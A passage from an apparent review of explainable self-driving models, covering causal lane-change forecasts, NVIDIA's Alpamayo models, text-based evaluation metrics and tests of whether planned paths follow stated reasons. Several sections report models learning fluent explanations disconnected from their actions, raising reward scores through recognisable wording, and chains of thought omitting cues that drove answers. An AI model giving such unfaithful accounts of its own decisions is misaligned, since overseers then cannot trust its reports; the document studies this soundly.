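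Class balancing also exaggerates the effects. Two thirds of the samples are lane changes, whereas in ordinary highD traffic only about 1.7% of moments fall within the five seconds before a lane change. If a critical time to collision raised the probability of a lane change from 40% to 85% in the balanced data, which matches the size of the reported effect, adjusting the odds for the true base rate would give a rise from about 0.6% to 4.8%. The relative increase is still large, but more than 95% of drivers in that situation would stay in their lane for the next five seconds.

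### From a speed difference to a left change

The model explains a single forecast by working backwards from the manoeuvre. At each arrow it calculates a "lift", which is how much the cause's observed state raises the probability of the effect's observed state above its usual level. Manzour and colleagues illustrate this with made-up probabilities for a vehicle that is much faster than the one ahead.

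| Step | Usual probability | Probability after the intervention | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster than vehicle ahead → critical time to collision | 0.18 | 0.62 | +0.44 |
| Critical time to collision → left change | 0.24 | 0.43 | +0.19 |

The resulting explanation is that the speed difference made the time to collision critical, which favoured a left change. It is also contrastive, meaning that it covers why the forecast was this manoeuvre and not another. In the same illustration, if the vehicle is already in the rightmost lane, the probability of a right change falls from 0.28 to 0.08, and this lift of −0.20 is the reason for ruling out that manoeuvre.

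It is easy to read too much into the lifts in a chain. If the speed difference affects left changes only through time to collision, and nothing else affects both, the numbers above imply a 0.20 probability of a left change when the time to collision is not critical. The speed difference then raises the probability of a left change from the usual 0.24 to 0.62 × 0.43 + 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.34, an increase of only 0.10, which is much less than either lift suggests.

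In a real example from highD, the model first forecast a left change 7.16 seconds before the vehicle reached the lane marking, and its probability for that change had reached 95% by the five-second point. The chain started with the speed limit, which supported a high speed, followed by a large speed difference from the vehicle ahead and then the time to collision. For a right change in another scene, the chain included a vehicle coming up from behind, a factor that LC-LLM's labelling rules leave out.

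### Is more trust justified?

In the near-crash paper, Manzour and colleagues argue that LC-LLM is a black box, while users of their own system can trace how each input affects the forecast. This is an advantage of the Bayesian calculation, but it doesn't extend to GPT-4's narration, and the evidence that the narrations are good consists of selected examples. It would take a separate study to find out whether passengers or engineers trust these systems more, or have reason to.

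There is more reason to think the causal explanations are faithful, because they come from the model that makes the forecast. But the forecast uses all 47 words that describe the scene, whereas the lift is calculated by changing one variable and averaging over the rest, so a critical time to collision gets the same lift in every scene. If a vehicle is already drifting strongly to the left, the model might forecast a left change whatever the time to collision, and the explanation could still list the time to collision as a supporting reason. The lifts reflect how the model behaves on average, but may not reflect how it made a particular forecast. Changing only the word for time to collision and running the forecast again would show whether it affected the forecast in each case.

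The earlier links in a chain, such as the one from speed difference to time to collision, describe how the traffic situation arose rather than how the model made its prediction. The model receives the time to collision as an input and doesn't have to calculate it from the speeds. This link is safe to believe because it follows from the definition of time to collision.

It is much less certain that the final arrow describes how drivers behave, because the data omit the most important cause, the driver's decision. A driver who has decided to overtake may speed up before pulling out. The decision then causes both the critical time to collision and the lane change, but the graph has no variable for decisions, so the lane change can only be attributed to the time to collision. Forbidding arrows from the manoeuvre to earlier measurements doesn't solve this, because the driver may have decided before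 those measurements were taken. An exit just outside the recorded area, like the one Wang and Gao suspect at one highD site, could cause the same kind of error by making drivers both slow down and move right.

Manzour and colleagues acknowledge that the causal model does not prove real-world causes. Better evidence about drivers would have to come from interventions on the traffic itself. For instance, experimenters could randomly vary the speed of a truck ahead in a driving simulator and record how many participants pull out to pass it.

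## Alpamayo: a driving model that states a reason before it plans a path

The systems described so far explain what another driver is about to do. The chip maker NVIDIA introduced a model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that plans a car's own path and writes the reason for it, and has since released three successors. All four are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output text and a driving path.

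### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 has two parts. The first is Cosmos-Reason, a language model that also accepts images and that NVIDIA had already trained on questions about physical scenes. It receives pictures from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. From these it writes a "chain of causation", NVIDIA's term for a short text, usually one to three sentences, that names a driving decision and its cause. At one building site, for example, it wrote that the car was moving right to avoid the construction barriers.

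The second part, the action expert, produces the path. Its output is 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair consists of an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which describes how sharply the car turns. Simple equations of motion convert these into speeds, headings and positions. For speed, the rule is

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + 0.1 × aᵢ,

so a car travelling at 10 m/s with an acceleration of −2 m/s² is doing 9.8 m/s a tenth of a second later. This representation rules out paths that no car could follow, such as a sudden jump sideways. NVIDIA's developers first tried training on raw positions, but noise in the sensor data got in the way.

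The action expert is a diffusion module, which starts with random accelerations and curvatures and refines them in about ten small steps:

new controls = old controls + 0.1 × f(old controls, scene, reason).

The function f is a neural network that has learned from recorded drives which direction leads from noise towards realistic driving. Different random starting values can produce different paths for the same text.

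Alpamayo-R1 writes the text before it plans the path, so the text can influence the path. But the action expert also has access to everything the language model has computed about the images and the car's recent motion. It could therefore plan the path without using the text, just as CoT-Drive's forecaster could make its predictions without using the text it receives.

### Labelling causes without looking ahead

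Alpamayo-R1 learned to write its reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. NVIDIA's developers found three faults in earlier datasets of this kind. Some texts, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to imply a particular action. Others cited background details like sunny weather. The third fault was hindsight. Annotators had often watched the whole clip and gave causes that the driver could not yet have seen.

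Each new label refers to a particular moment, the keyframe. When a driver reacts to something, the keyframe is usually half a second before the car starts to slow down or move over. Drivers generally take longer than that to react, so whatever they responded to should already be visible. Human annotators first watch only the two seconds before the keyframe and list anything that might matter, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian. They then watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering. Finally, they write the explanation, using only route instructions, traffic rules and causes from their first list. A second annotator checks each label, and experienced auditors recheck 10 to 20% of them.

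People produced or verified only about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest, following a similar procedure. The models received both the earlier and later video, along with the car's path, but were told to identify possible causes from the earlier part only. This instruction is a weaker safeguard than the one for human annotators, whose software keeps the two parts separate.

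These steps stop a label from citing an event that has not happened yet, but annotators still use hindsight to choose among the visible causes. Suppose a car slows near a pedestrian at the kerb and a van with its brake lights on. Both are visible before the keyframe, so both can go on the first list. If the later video shows the pedestrian stepping into the road, an annotator will probably name the pedestrian, even if the driver was braking for the van. The labels also give the presumed motives of human drivers, and Alpamayo-R1 learns to state these as the reasons for its own plans.

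To check quality, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 labels, including whether the stated cause explained the decision. Its answers matched those of human checkers 92% of the time. On this test, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. However, GPT-5 also served as a labeller, so it may have rated explanations like its own more highly.

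### Rewards for reasons, agreement and driving

After learning to imitate these labels, the model still sometimes named causes that were not in the scene or planned a path that did not match its text. In one example, the text described the car stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but the planned path stopped halfway and never continued.

NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each scene, the model generates several pairs of text and path. Each pair i receives a total reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

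Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group.

Training raises the probability of pairs with a high advantage relative to the others, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward has three components. For the first, another AI model compares the text with the reference label and scores it from 0 to 5. The second measures whether the text and the path agree. A program extracts the intended action from the text, such as slowing down and keeping lane, and checks it against the acceleration and steering in the path. This component is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. The third depends only on the path, and is higher for paths that stay close to the human driver's, avoid collisions and are smooth.

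The table shows the effect on a model with half a billion weights. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning score (out of 5) | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + rewards for reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
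| + all three, including safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row is the most informative for deciding whether to trust the text. Rewarding good explanations raised their score by 45% but made the text agree with the path less often. A better-sounding reason therefore did not indicate a closer connection to the driving. NVIDIA's developers warn that optimising reasoning quality alone can produce fluent explanations that are disconnected from the action.

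The reward for agreement corrected much of this, but it checks only the stated action, not the reason for it. If the text is "moving right to avoid the barriers", the program checks whether the path goes right. It would give the same reward for "moving right to avoid a parked lorry", even with no lorry in the scene. The reasoning score should catch an invented lorry, but it compares the text with a label, so it measures plausibility. Neither reward requires the barriers to have affected the path. Researchers outside NVIDIA have since tested this by changing the stated reasons or the scenes.

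Some of the rise in agreement from 0.62 to 0.85 may also reflect clearer wording. The program gives a score of 0 when it can't identify an action in the text, so the model can improve its score by using phrases the program recognises. In addition, the language model writes a version of the path as tokens during reinforcement learning, so that training can adjust text and path together. But on the road the action expert plans the path instead, so the agreement has to carry over to the paths it plans.

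### Whether the text improves the driving

NVIDIA compared three versions of the half-billion-weight model on difficult scenes, all trained on the same clips. Each version proposed six paths, and only the one closest to the human driver's path counted. The error was 0.994 m for the version that planned a path without writing anything, 0.928 m for the version that first listed basic actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and 0.868 m for the version that wrote full explanations. The drop from 0.994 m to 0.868 m is the paper's headline improvement of 12%. About half of that improvement came from naming the actions without giving reasons for them. For a larger model on ordinary scenes, the share was nearly three quarters.

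A path that resembles the one a human driver took in a recording may still cause problems when the car follows it. NVIDIA therefore also tests its models in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. When the simulated car leaves the recorded route, AlpaSim generates the images its cameras would capture from the new position. The main score is the average number of kilometres between incidents, in which the car leaves the road or comes too close to another road user.

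In 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, the version with explanations left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the version without. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, or from about three scenes to two, with a margin of error of two to three percentage points on each figure. The overall score rose from 0.38 to 0.50, but when NVIDIA left out close encounters that were not the car's fault, the scores were almost identical (0.86 and 0.87). The other vehicles followed their recorded tracks whatever the car did. The results also exclude incidents in which the car had strayed more than 4 m from the original route, which avoids errors caused by poor images but may also remove some of the worst driving.

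### Later versions

NVIDIA renamed the original model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. The released version has 10 billion weights, 20 times as many as the version used in most of the experiments above. The scores in this table come from NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet from August.

| Model | Release | Weights | Main changes | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | Early 2026 | 10 billion | First public version | 0.73 |
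| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Follows route instructions, answers questions, accepts different camera layouts | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | All-round cameras, names manoeuvres, marks objects in images, labels new data | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | Small enough for a car, writes reasons only when needed | Not in the fact sheet |

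Alpamayo 1.5 scores much higher than Alpamayo 1, but the scores depend heavily on the test. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), gives version 1.5 an AlpaSim score of 0.81 on 910 scenes, while the later figure of 1.37 is for 913 scenes. Three extra scenes can hardly explain a difference that large, so the scoring, the software or the model's settings have probably changed. The card also repeats the original paper's gains in reasoning and agreement, but a leftover editing note beside them says to update the number once a 10-billion-weight model exists, so those gains are weak evidence about version 1.5.

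Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of its predecessor, but the difference in their AlpaSim scores is within the margins of error. Its path error is 0.911 m, compared with 0.916 m for its predecessor. On a test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, NVIDIA reports scores of 0.433 for 2 Super, 0.414 for version 1.5 and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. In the release announcement, however, NVIDIA ranked 2 Super first on every driving benchmark it had evaluated.

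The larger change in August was that NVIDIA put the whole family under a licence that allows commercial use, including selling adapted versions. Companies can use 2 Super to train smaller models or to label their own recordings. The labelling function normally receives the path that the car later took. For a clip without one, NVIDIA instructs users to have the model predict a path and treat it as the one the car drove. The resulting label gives a reason for the model's own guess, and a smaller model trained on such labels would learn these reasons as though they explained real driving.

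NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Edge further with reinforcement learning in simulation, where each action changes what the car encounters next. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), this improved its driving by 48.9% over the best version without such training. That version was NVIDIA's own earlier checkpoint, so the figure doesn't show how Edge compares with other models. NVIDIA also used a judge model, AlpaJudge, both to reward Edge's explanations and to evaluate them. High AlpaJudge scores are weak evidence that the explanations are good, because Edge was trained to get them.

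Edge saves time by writing nothing during routine driving. An investigator will therefore have no stated reason for many moments, including any in which the model wrongly treated a dangerous situation as routine.

### Delay, and which cars run it

The original paper reports a delay of 99 ms from camera image to path on a powerful workstation processor. Generating the 40-token explanation took 70 ms, and a version without explanations took 29 ms in total. The paper also describes city drives in a test vehicle without human intervention, but doesn't give the distance or number of trips.

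The delay depends on the model and the hardware. An outside team that compressed Alpamayo 1.5 into *SIMFORGE-D1.5* timed the original on an older data-centre processor and found a median of 1.69 seconds over three runs. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 23 m in that time. The team had a reason to make the original look slow, but it reported that its own version was only 8% faster.

An automatically generated summary on NVIDIA's page lists a delay of 160 to 190 ms for Edge on DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer designed for cars. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 m in that time. Edge is much closer to practical use than the 10-billion-weight model, though its delay is longer than the 99 ms in the paper, which came from hardware that production cars do not carry.

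NVIDIA's August fact sheet describes the models published by then as teacher models that run in data centres. Cars would run smaller models trained to imitate them, and NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with these smaller models in late 2026 or early 2027. The carmakers Lucid and JLR and the ride-hailing company Uber have expressed interest in Alpamayo, but the fact sheet distinguishes both this interest and the 600,000 downloads from confirmed use. NVIDIA's own test vehicle therefore remains the clearest case of an Alpamayo model driving on public roads.

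### A small driving model without reasons

In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released a driving model with 68 million weights, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1 or 1.5. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the model outperforms both in AlpaSim. The model generates no explanations. Its inputs are the current image from a front camera, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three points along the route ahead. Training took less than a day on eight data-centre processors and used about 1,800 hours of public recordings, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.

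KE:SAI designed the training to prevent two shortcuts. A driving model can score well on recordings by assuming that the car will keep its present speed, because in most recorded moments it does. Such a model brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A model can also steer towards the route points without attending to the road, even when a point lies off it. KE:SAI's model therefore first learns to recognise objects and road layout without being given its speed or the route points. It then learns to plan using its speed, and receives route points only in the final stage. Even then, KE:SAI hides each of the three points 91% of the time, so about three quarters of the examples (0.91³) have none.

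Like Alpamayo, the KE:SAI model generates its path by diffusion, which allows it to choose one road at a fork. A simpler model that minimises its average error may aim between the two roads, because that is the average of the two correct paths.

The result is good evidence that a model doesn't need to state reasons to match Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in this simulator. It doesn't show that explanations are useless to Alpamayo, because the two teams' models differ in almost everything else. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped its model handle the look of the simulator's reconstructed images. NVIDIA also gives two very different scores for Alpamayo 1.5, so the size of KE:SAI's lead over that model depends on which version of the test KE:SAI used. A fairer test of explanations would add a text component to KE:SAI's model and change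 nothing else. NVIDIA came closer to this by comparing versions with and without text, and found a modest benefit from the text.

The shortcuts can also affect the explanations. Alpamayo also receives the car's recent motion, so it could learn to continue at the present speed. It might then write "keeping speed because the road ahead is clear" even when it had failed to detect a hazard.

### Explanations from a planner's own concepts

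The self-driving company Motional and researchers at MIT have developed CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), which explains a car's decisions in real time without using a language model to generate the reasons. It adds explanations to a neural network that plans the car's path by relating the network's internal processing to concepts that people understand. According to Motional's *Newsroom*, *Nature* published the work as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

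Alpamayo learns from examples what a good reason looks like, and its developers then have to train the path to agree with the text. CW-Net is instead meant to make the planner's own processing understandable, so its explanations are more likely to be faithful, though this isn't guaranteed. If the planner's decision depends on the concepts, switching off a concept such as "cyclist nearby" should change the path whenever that concept is the stated reason. The path might stay the same if CW-Net only detects the concepts alongside the decision. Concepts are also less flexible than free text, because the explanations can't include a cause for which CW-Net has no concept.

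The researchers installed CW-Net in a real self-driving car and examined whether its explanations improved the human driver's understanding of the car. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that the explanations helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. A driver who knows why the car has stopped can judge whether it is likely to stop again and whether to take over. Motional has an interest in the result and names its chief executive, Laura Major, among the paper's contributors.

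Predicting the car's behaviour is a more demanding test of an explanation than rating how convincing it sounds, because an explanation unconnected to the planner would usually do little to help anticipate the planner's next mistake. This still tests usefulness, not faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows.

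## BDD-X and DriveBench: judging explanations by their text

Few research groups can put a car that explains its decisions on the road and test its driver, as the CW-Net team did. Most compare the generated explanation with a reference text, which is how LC-LLM got its score of 97.2. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the result depends on who wrote the reference and on the comparison method.

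### Reasons written by observers

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, which became a standard source of reference explanations. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, each about 40 seconds long. Crowd workers who knew US traffic rules watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. For each action, they wrote what the driver did and why in separate boxes, producing more than 26,000 pairs. For example, a car moves into the left lane because the school bus in front of it is stopping.

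None of the reasons come from the drivers. The workers could rewind the video, so they often knew what happened next. Kim and colleagues call the reasons post-hoc rationalizations, but argue that visible evidence usually shows why a driver acted. When researchers use BDD-X to score a car's explanation of its actions, they compare it with a guess about a human driver's motives, as with Alpamayo-R1's labels.

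*To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) raised another problem with BDD-X, finding that a large portion of its videos show ordinary driving that needs no explanation. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) offers an alternative dataset, recorded by drivers in London who commented aloud as they drove. Their remarks are closer to a driver's own reasons, but the dataset has only 9.5 hours of driving and a vocabulary of 34 words. Researchers still use BDD-X, and *X-Blocks* (2026) analyses 16,392 of its explanations, which average 13.8 words.

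### Counting shared words

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference is "the car moves left because the truck ahead is slow".

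| Generated text | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car moves right because the truck ahead is slow | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 65.8 |
| It is pulling out to pass a slower lorry | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

The text with the wrong direction scores 65.8. The correct paraphrase scores nothing, because the only word it shares with the reference is "is".

CIDEr, a score from image captioning, gives more weight to unusual word sequences:

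weight = frequency in the text × log(number of scenes / number of scenes whose references contain the sequence).

CIDEr converts each text into a list of weights, g for the generated text and r for the reference. Their similarity is (g · r) / (|g| |r|), averaged over sequences of one to four words. Papers scale the result, so scores can go well above 100. The weighting stops a text from scoring well just by containing "the car". But CIDEr doesn't account for left and right being opposites, and because both words are common in driving data, confusing them may lower the score only slightly.

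The same fault appears with real answers. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents questions and answers about driving videos from the self-driving company Wayve. In one video, the car was overtaking a cyclist on the right, but a model that answered "I am overtaking the cyclist on the left" got a CIDEr score of 349.5. In another, the human answer was "Stop, Red light", and a model that gave the same action and reason in a full sentence scored 18.6.

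CIDEr can also reward reasons that have nothing to do with the scene, since "because the light is red" is a good guess for any car that stops. Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate the same videos. When both described an action in identical words, their reasons scored 200.7 against each other. A reason taken from a different video with the same action description still scored 136.7, about two thirds as much.

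### RAG-Driver's borrowed examples

*RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the period when these scores were the main measure of success. A language model with 7 billion weights receives a driving video and the car's recent speed and steering. A search program finds two similar scenes in the BDD-X training data and adds their human-written descriptions and reasons to the prompt. The model writes what the car is doing and why, and predicts its next speed and course.

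RAG-Driver's reasons scored 109.1 on CIDEr, compared with 102.7 for the best earlier system and 69.5 for the best model from Kim and colleagues. Two human annotators scored 97.5 against each other, but on different clips, so RAG-Driver's higher score doesn't show that it explains driving better than people do.

A version without the retrieved examples scored only 58.9. The examples nearly doubled the score for reasons, but cut the course error by only a fifth and left the speed error almost unchanged (0.69 m/s with them and 0.67 m/s without). Much of the gain in the reasons may come from wording taken from the examples. Yuan and colleagues trained the search program to group scenes whose human-written texts were similar, and they measured similarity with the same kind of word weighting that CIDEr uses. The retrieved reasons were therefore likely to contain the words that raise a CIDEr score.

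RAG-Driver's CIDEr score fell to 17.1 on 58 questions about drives in London narrated by a professional driving instructor. The model may have interpreted the unfamiliar streets less accurately, or the instructor may have used different words from the BDD-X annotators, and CIDEr cannot distinguish between the two.

### Language models as judges

Marcu and colleagues trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, to replace word counting. Given a question, a human answer and a model's answer, it estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. Its judgments matched human labels on 95% of held-out examples. They also ranked 17 sets of answers, 15 from models and two from people, by average score. Lingo-Judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4 as a judge and 0.85 for CIDEr.

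CIDEr's 0.85 is higher than the cyclist example suggests, because errors on single answers partly cancel out in an average. CIDEr can still rank systems badly. A model fine-tuned on LingoQA's text without images scored 51.0 on CIDEr, above the 42.8 of GPT-4V, which was given the video. Lingo-Judge rated 38.8% of the text-only model's answers correct and 59.6% of GPT-4V's.

Lingo-Judge is less reliable on long answers. It rated 45.4% of the answers from Fuyu, a wordy model, as correct, compared with 17.7% for human raters. GPT-4 also made mistakes as a judge. In one case, it credited a model with getting a traffic light's colour right when the model had named the wrong colour. The prompt had told GPT-4 to be compassionate and to reward partly correct answers, so a stricter prompt might have helped.

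Later judging prompts are stricter. The judge in *WaymoQA* (2025) gives up to 50 points for correctness, 30 for completeness and 20 for clarity, and is instructed not to reward a long answer that gets the main fact wrong. But the judge itself may be an older model. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) follows an official scoring script that still uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to compare driving reasoning with human-written steps.

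Evidence that such judges agree with people is mixed. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) compares the scores of one model, GLM-4.7, with those of three experts who did not know its ratings, and concludes that the model reliably approximates expert judgement. In a study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another much more than three people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). No judge can closely match the average of people who disagree that much, but the result is still a reason not to treat agreement among model judges as proof that they are right.

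### DriveBench: answers without a picture

A judge that reads only an explanation's text can't tell whether the model used the images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this with DriveBench in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*. The benchmark has 200 street scenes from an existing dataset and 1,261 questions about what nearby objects were doing, what they would do next, how the ego vehicle was moving and what it should do. The researchers damaged the images in 15 ways, including darkness, fog, water on the lens and lost frames, and in a final test replaced them with solid black.

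The 12 vision-language models, which take in images and write text, included GPT-4o, several open models and two models fine-tuned for driving. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the answers and explanations from 0 to 100. Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for planning, and accuracy on questions about how an object is moving, where guessing would get about 33%.

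| Model | Planning score, clear images | Planning score, black images | Accuracy on motion, clear images | Accuracy on motion, black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 73.2 | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 57.0 | 41.7 | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 61.3 | 53.4 | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.3 | 27.6 | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

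GPT-4o did about as well with no picture as with a clear one. Damaged images hardly affected it either, and its planning score averaged 75.4 over the 15 kinds of damage. People did noticeably worse with damaged images. But three of the models in the table lost more than 20 points of accuracy on black images. Two of them scored below chance, perhaps because they often declined to answer, which would be better in a car than a confident guess.

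A model can use general knowledge to answer without a picture. The questions name the camera and give an object's position in the image, and an object in the middle of the front camera's view is often a vehicle going straight ahead. In the source data, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the ego vehicle's movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but models could still choose the most common one. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage.

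Planning questions are even easier to answer this way. Asked which actions could cause a collision with an object in a blurred image, GPT-4o listed sudden acceleration and changing lanes, and advised a steady speed and clear signals. The judge gave this answer 87 out of 100 and praised its understanding, though the advice is sound on almost any road. GPT-4o scored 0 on a question about which way an object in the same scene was moving.

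The judge's score also depended on what information it was given. It gave one answer 86 points when it had only the reference and the marking scheme, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. The marking scheme gave points for explanations. People got 93.3% of the motion questions right but received an average of only 47.7 from the judge, probably because they chose an option without writing a reason.

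Models could sometimes detect that an image was unusable. When the question mentioned the damage, many replied that they couldn't tell. DriveBench counted such replies as wrong, although a driver would want to know that the camera image is unusable. The models' accuracy fell, and GPT-4o lost 13 points on dark images.

The black-image test shows that a model can get its score without the picture, but the model might still use the picture when there is one and guess otherwise. The models are all old now, and the comparison between them is uneven because Xie and colleagues favoured scenes that GPT-4o could interpret.

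### Newer tests and current models

*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) repeated the check with newer open models on questions about driving in different regions. The accuracy of its three stronger models fell by 11 to 17 percentage points when the images were removed, so the models were using them. They still answered 46% to 49% of the questions correctly without images, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Blurring the images lowered accuracy by only one to four points, which suggests that the models relied more on the rough layout of a scene than on its details.

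Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, correct how DriveBench treats "I can't tell" answers. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, asks each question twice, once with the images needed to answer it and once with something essential left out, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. A model succeeds only if it answers the first version correctly and declines to answer the second. A stricter score also requires it to mark all the relevant evidence in the images. The table gives results on 2,830 questions for the two models that Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned.

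| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Declines without it | Both | Both, and marks all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 82.9% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 83.4% | 98.2% | 82.1% | 62.8% |

Gemma was the best of five models before fine-tuning. Qwen correctly judged how a vehicle was moving in 83.2% of cases but passed both versions of the question in only 1.1%. So it almost always gave an answer even without the frames it needed, a flaw that an ordinary accuracy score can miss.

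Fine-tuning helped a lot, which suggests that the problem comes partly from training. Some of the improvement may be shallow, because a model could learn to decline whenever a prompt contains fewer images than usual. Nguyen and colleagues tested only open models, all much weaker than current frontier systems.

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose frontier models steer a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past halfway in up to three attempts each. Models can't earn points for fluent answers in this test, but the test doesn't measure explanations.

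### Readers cannot see the cause

Better references and judges can often confirm an explanation's facts about the scene, but Jacovi and Goldberg's point that readers can't judge faithfulness still applies. Kim and colleagues' original experiment illustrates this. Their driving network used an attention map, which gives more weight to some parts of the image than to others. They built three text generators. The first used the driving network's own map, the second used a separate map trained to resemble it, and the third could focus anywhere in the image.

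Human raters accepted 62.4% of the explanations from the generator that shared the driving network's attention map, 66.0% from the one with a similar map and 64.0% from the unconstrained one. The generator most closely linked to the driving network therefore scored lowest, but with 250 clips, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is only nine explanations. Both linked generators scored higher on CIDEr than the unconstrained one, but Kim and colleagues themselves describe this as a gain in plausibility. Even the shared map shows only which parts of the image could have influenced the driving.

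Some recent work uses "faithfulness" for a score that still depends on readers' judgement. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), two annotators read 200 pieces of driving reasoning and rated them for grounding in the scene, absence of invented details, specificity and coherence. The paper calls the total a "causal-faithfulness score". Such checks can catch an invented pedestrian, but the annotators couldn't tell whether a real pedestrian had affected the planned path.

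In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that driving reasoning should be judged by how it connects to action, not just by how coherent the text is. Measuring that connection requires changing the stated reason or the scene and observing the effect.

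## Experiments on whether the planned path follows the stated reason

A chain of thought can leave out what drove a model's answer. Researchers often show this by planting a cue that affects the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which cues missing from the reasoning shifted a language model's answers by up to 36%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) looks for such omissions, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Other researchers reply, as Manalu and colleagues note, that omitting one influential factor doesn't settle whether the reasoning is faithful. Incomplete reasoning may still help predict what the model will do.

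In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or a change in brightness to the camera images of 1,996 scenes and compared the output of Alpamayo 1, a driving model, before and after. The planned path moved by 4.1 m on average when the stated reason stayed the same word for word, and by 21.8 m when the wording changed. Their formula appears to sum the squared distances at all 64 points of the path before taking the root, so the typical distances at each point would be about 0.5 m and 2.7 m. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning that the path has changed too. But poor images could disturb the text and the path separately, and they call the link correlational, so testing whether the path depends on the reason would require changing the reason itself.

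### DriveMind: planning without pictures or reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset called DriveMind so they could remove a driving model's inputs one at a time. It has about 50,000 samples of real driving in 61 kinds of situation. Each sample contains camera images, a text giving the car's motion and route (the "priors"), a chain of thought, and the path the human driver took. GPT-4.1 wrote the chains of thought. Its prompt included the path the driver went on to take and an instruction to sound predictive, so these reasons are hindsight labels, like LC-LLM's.

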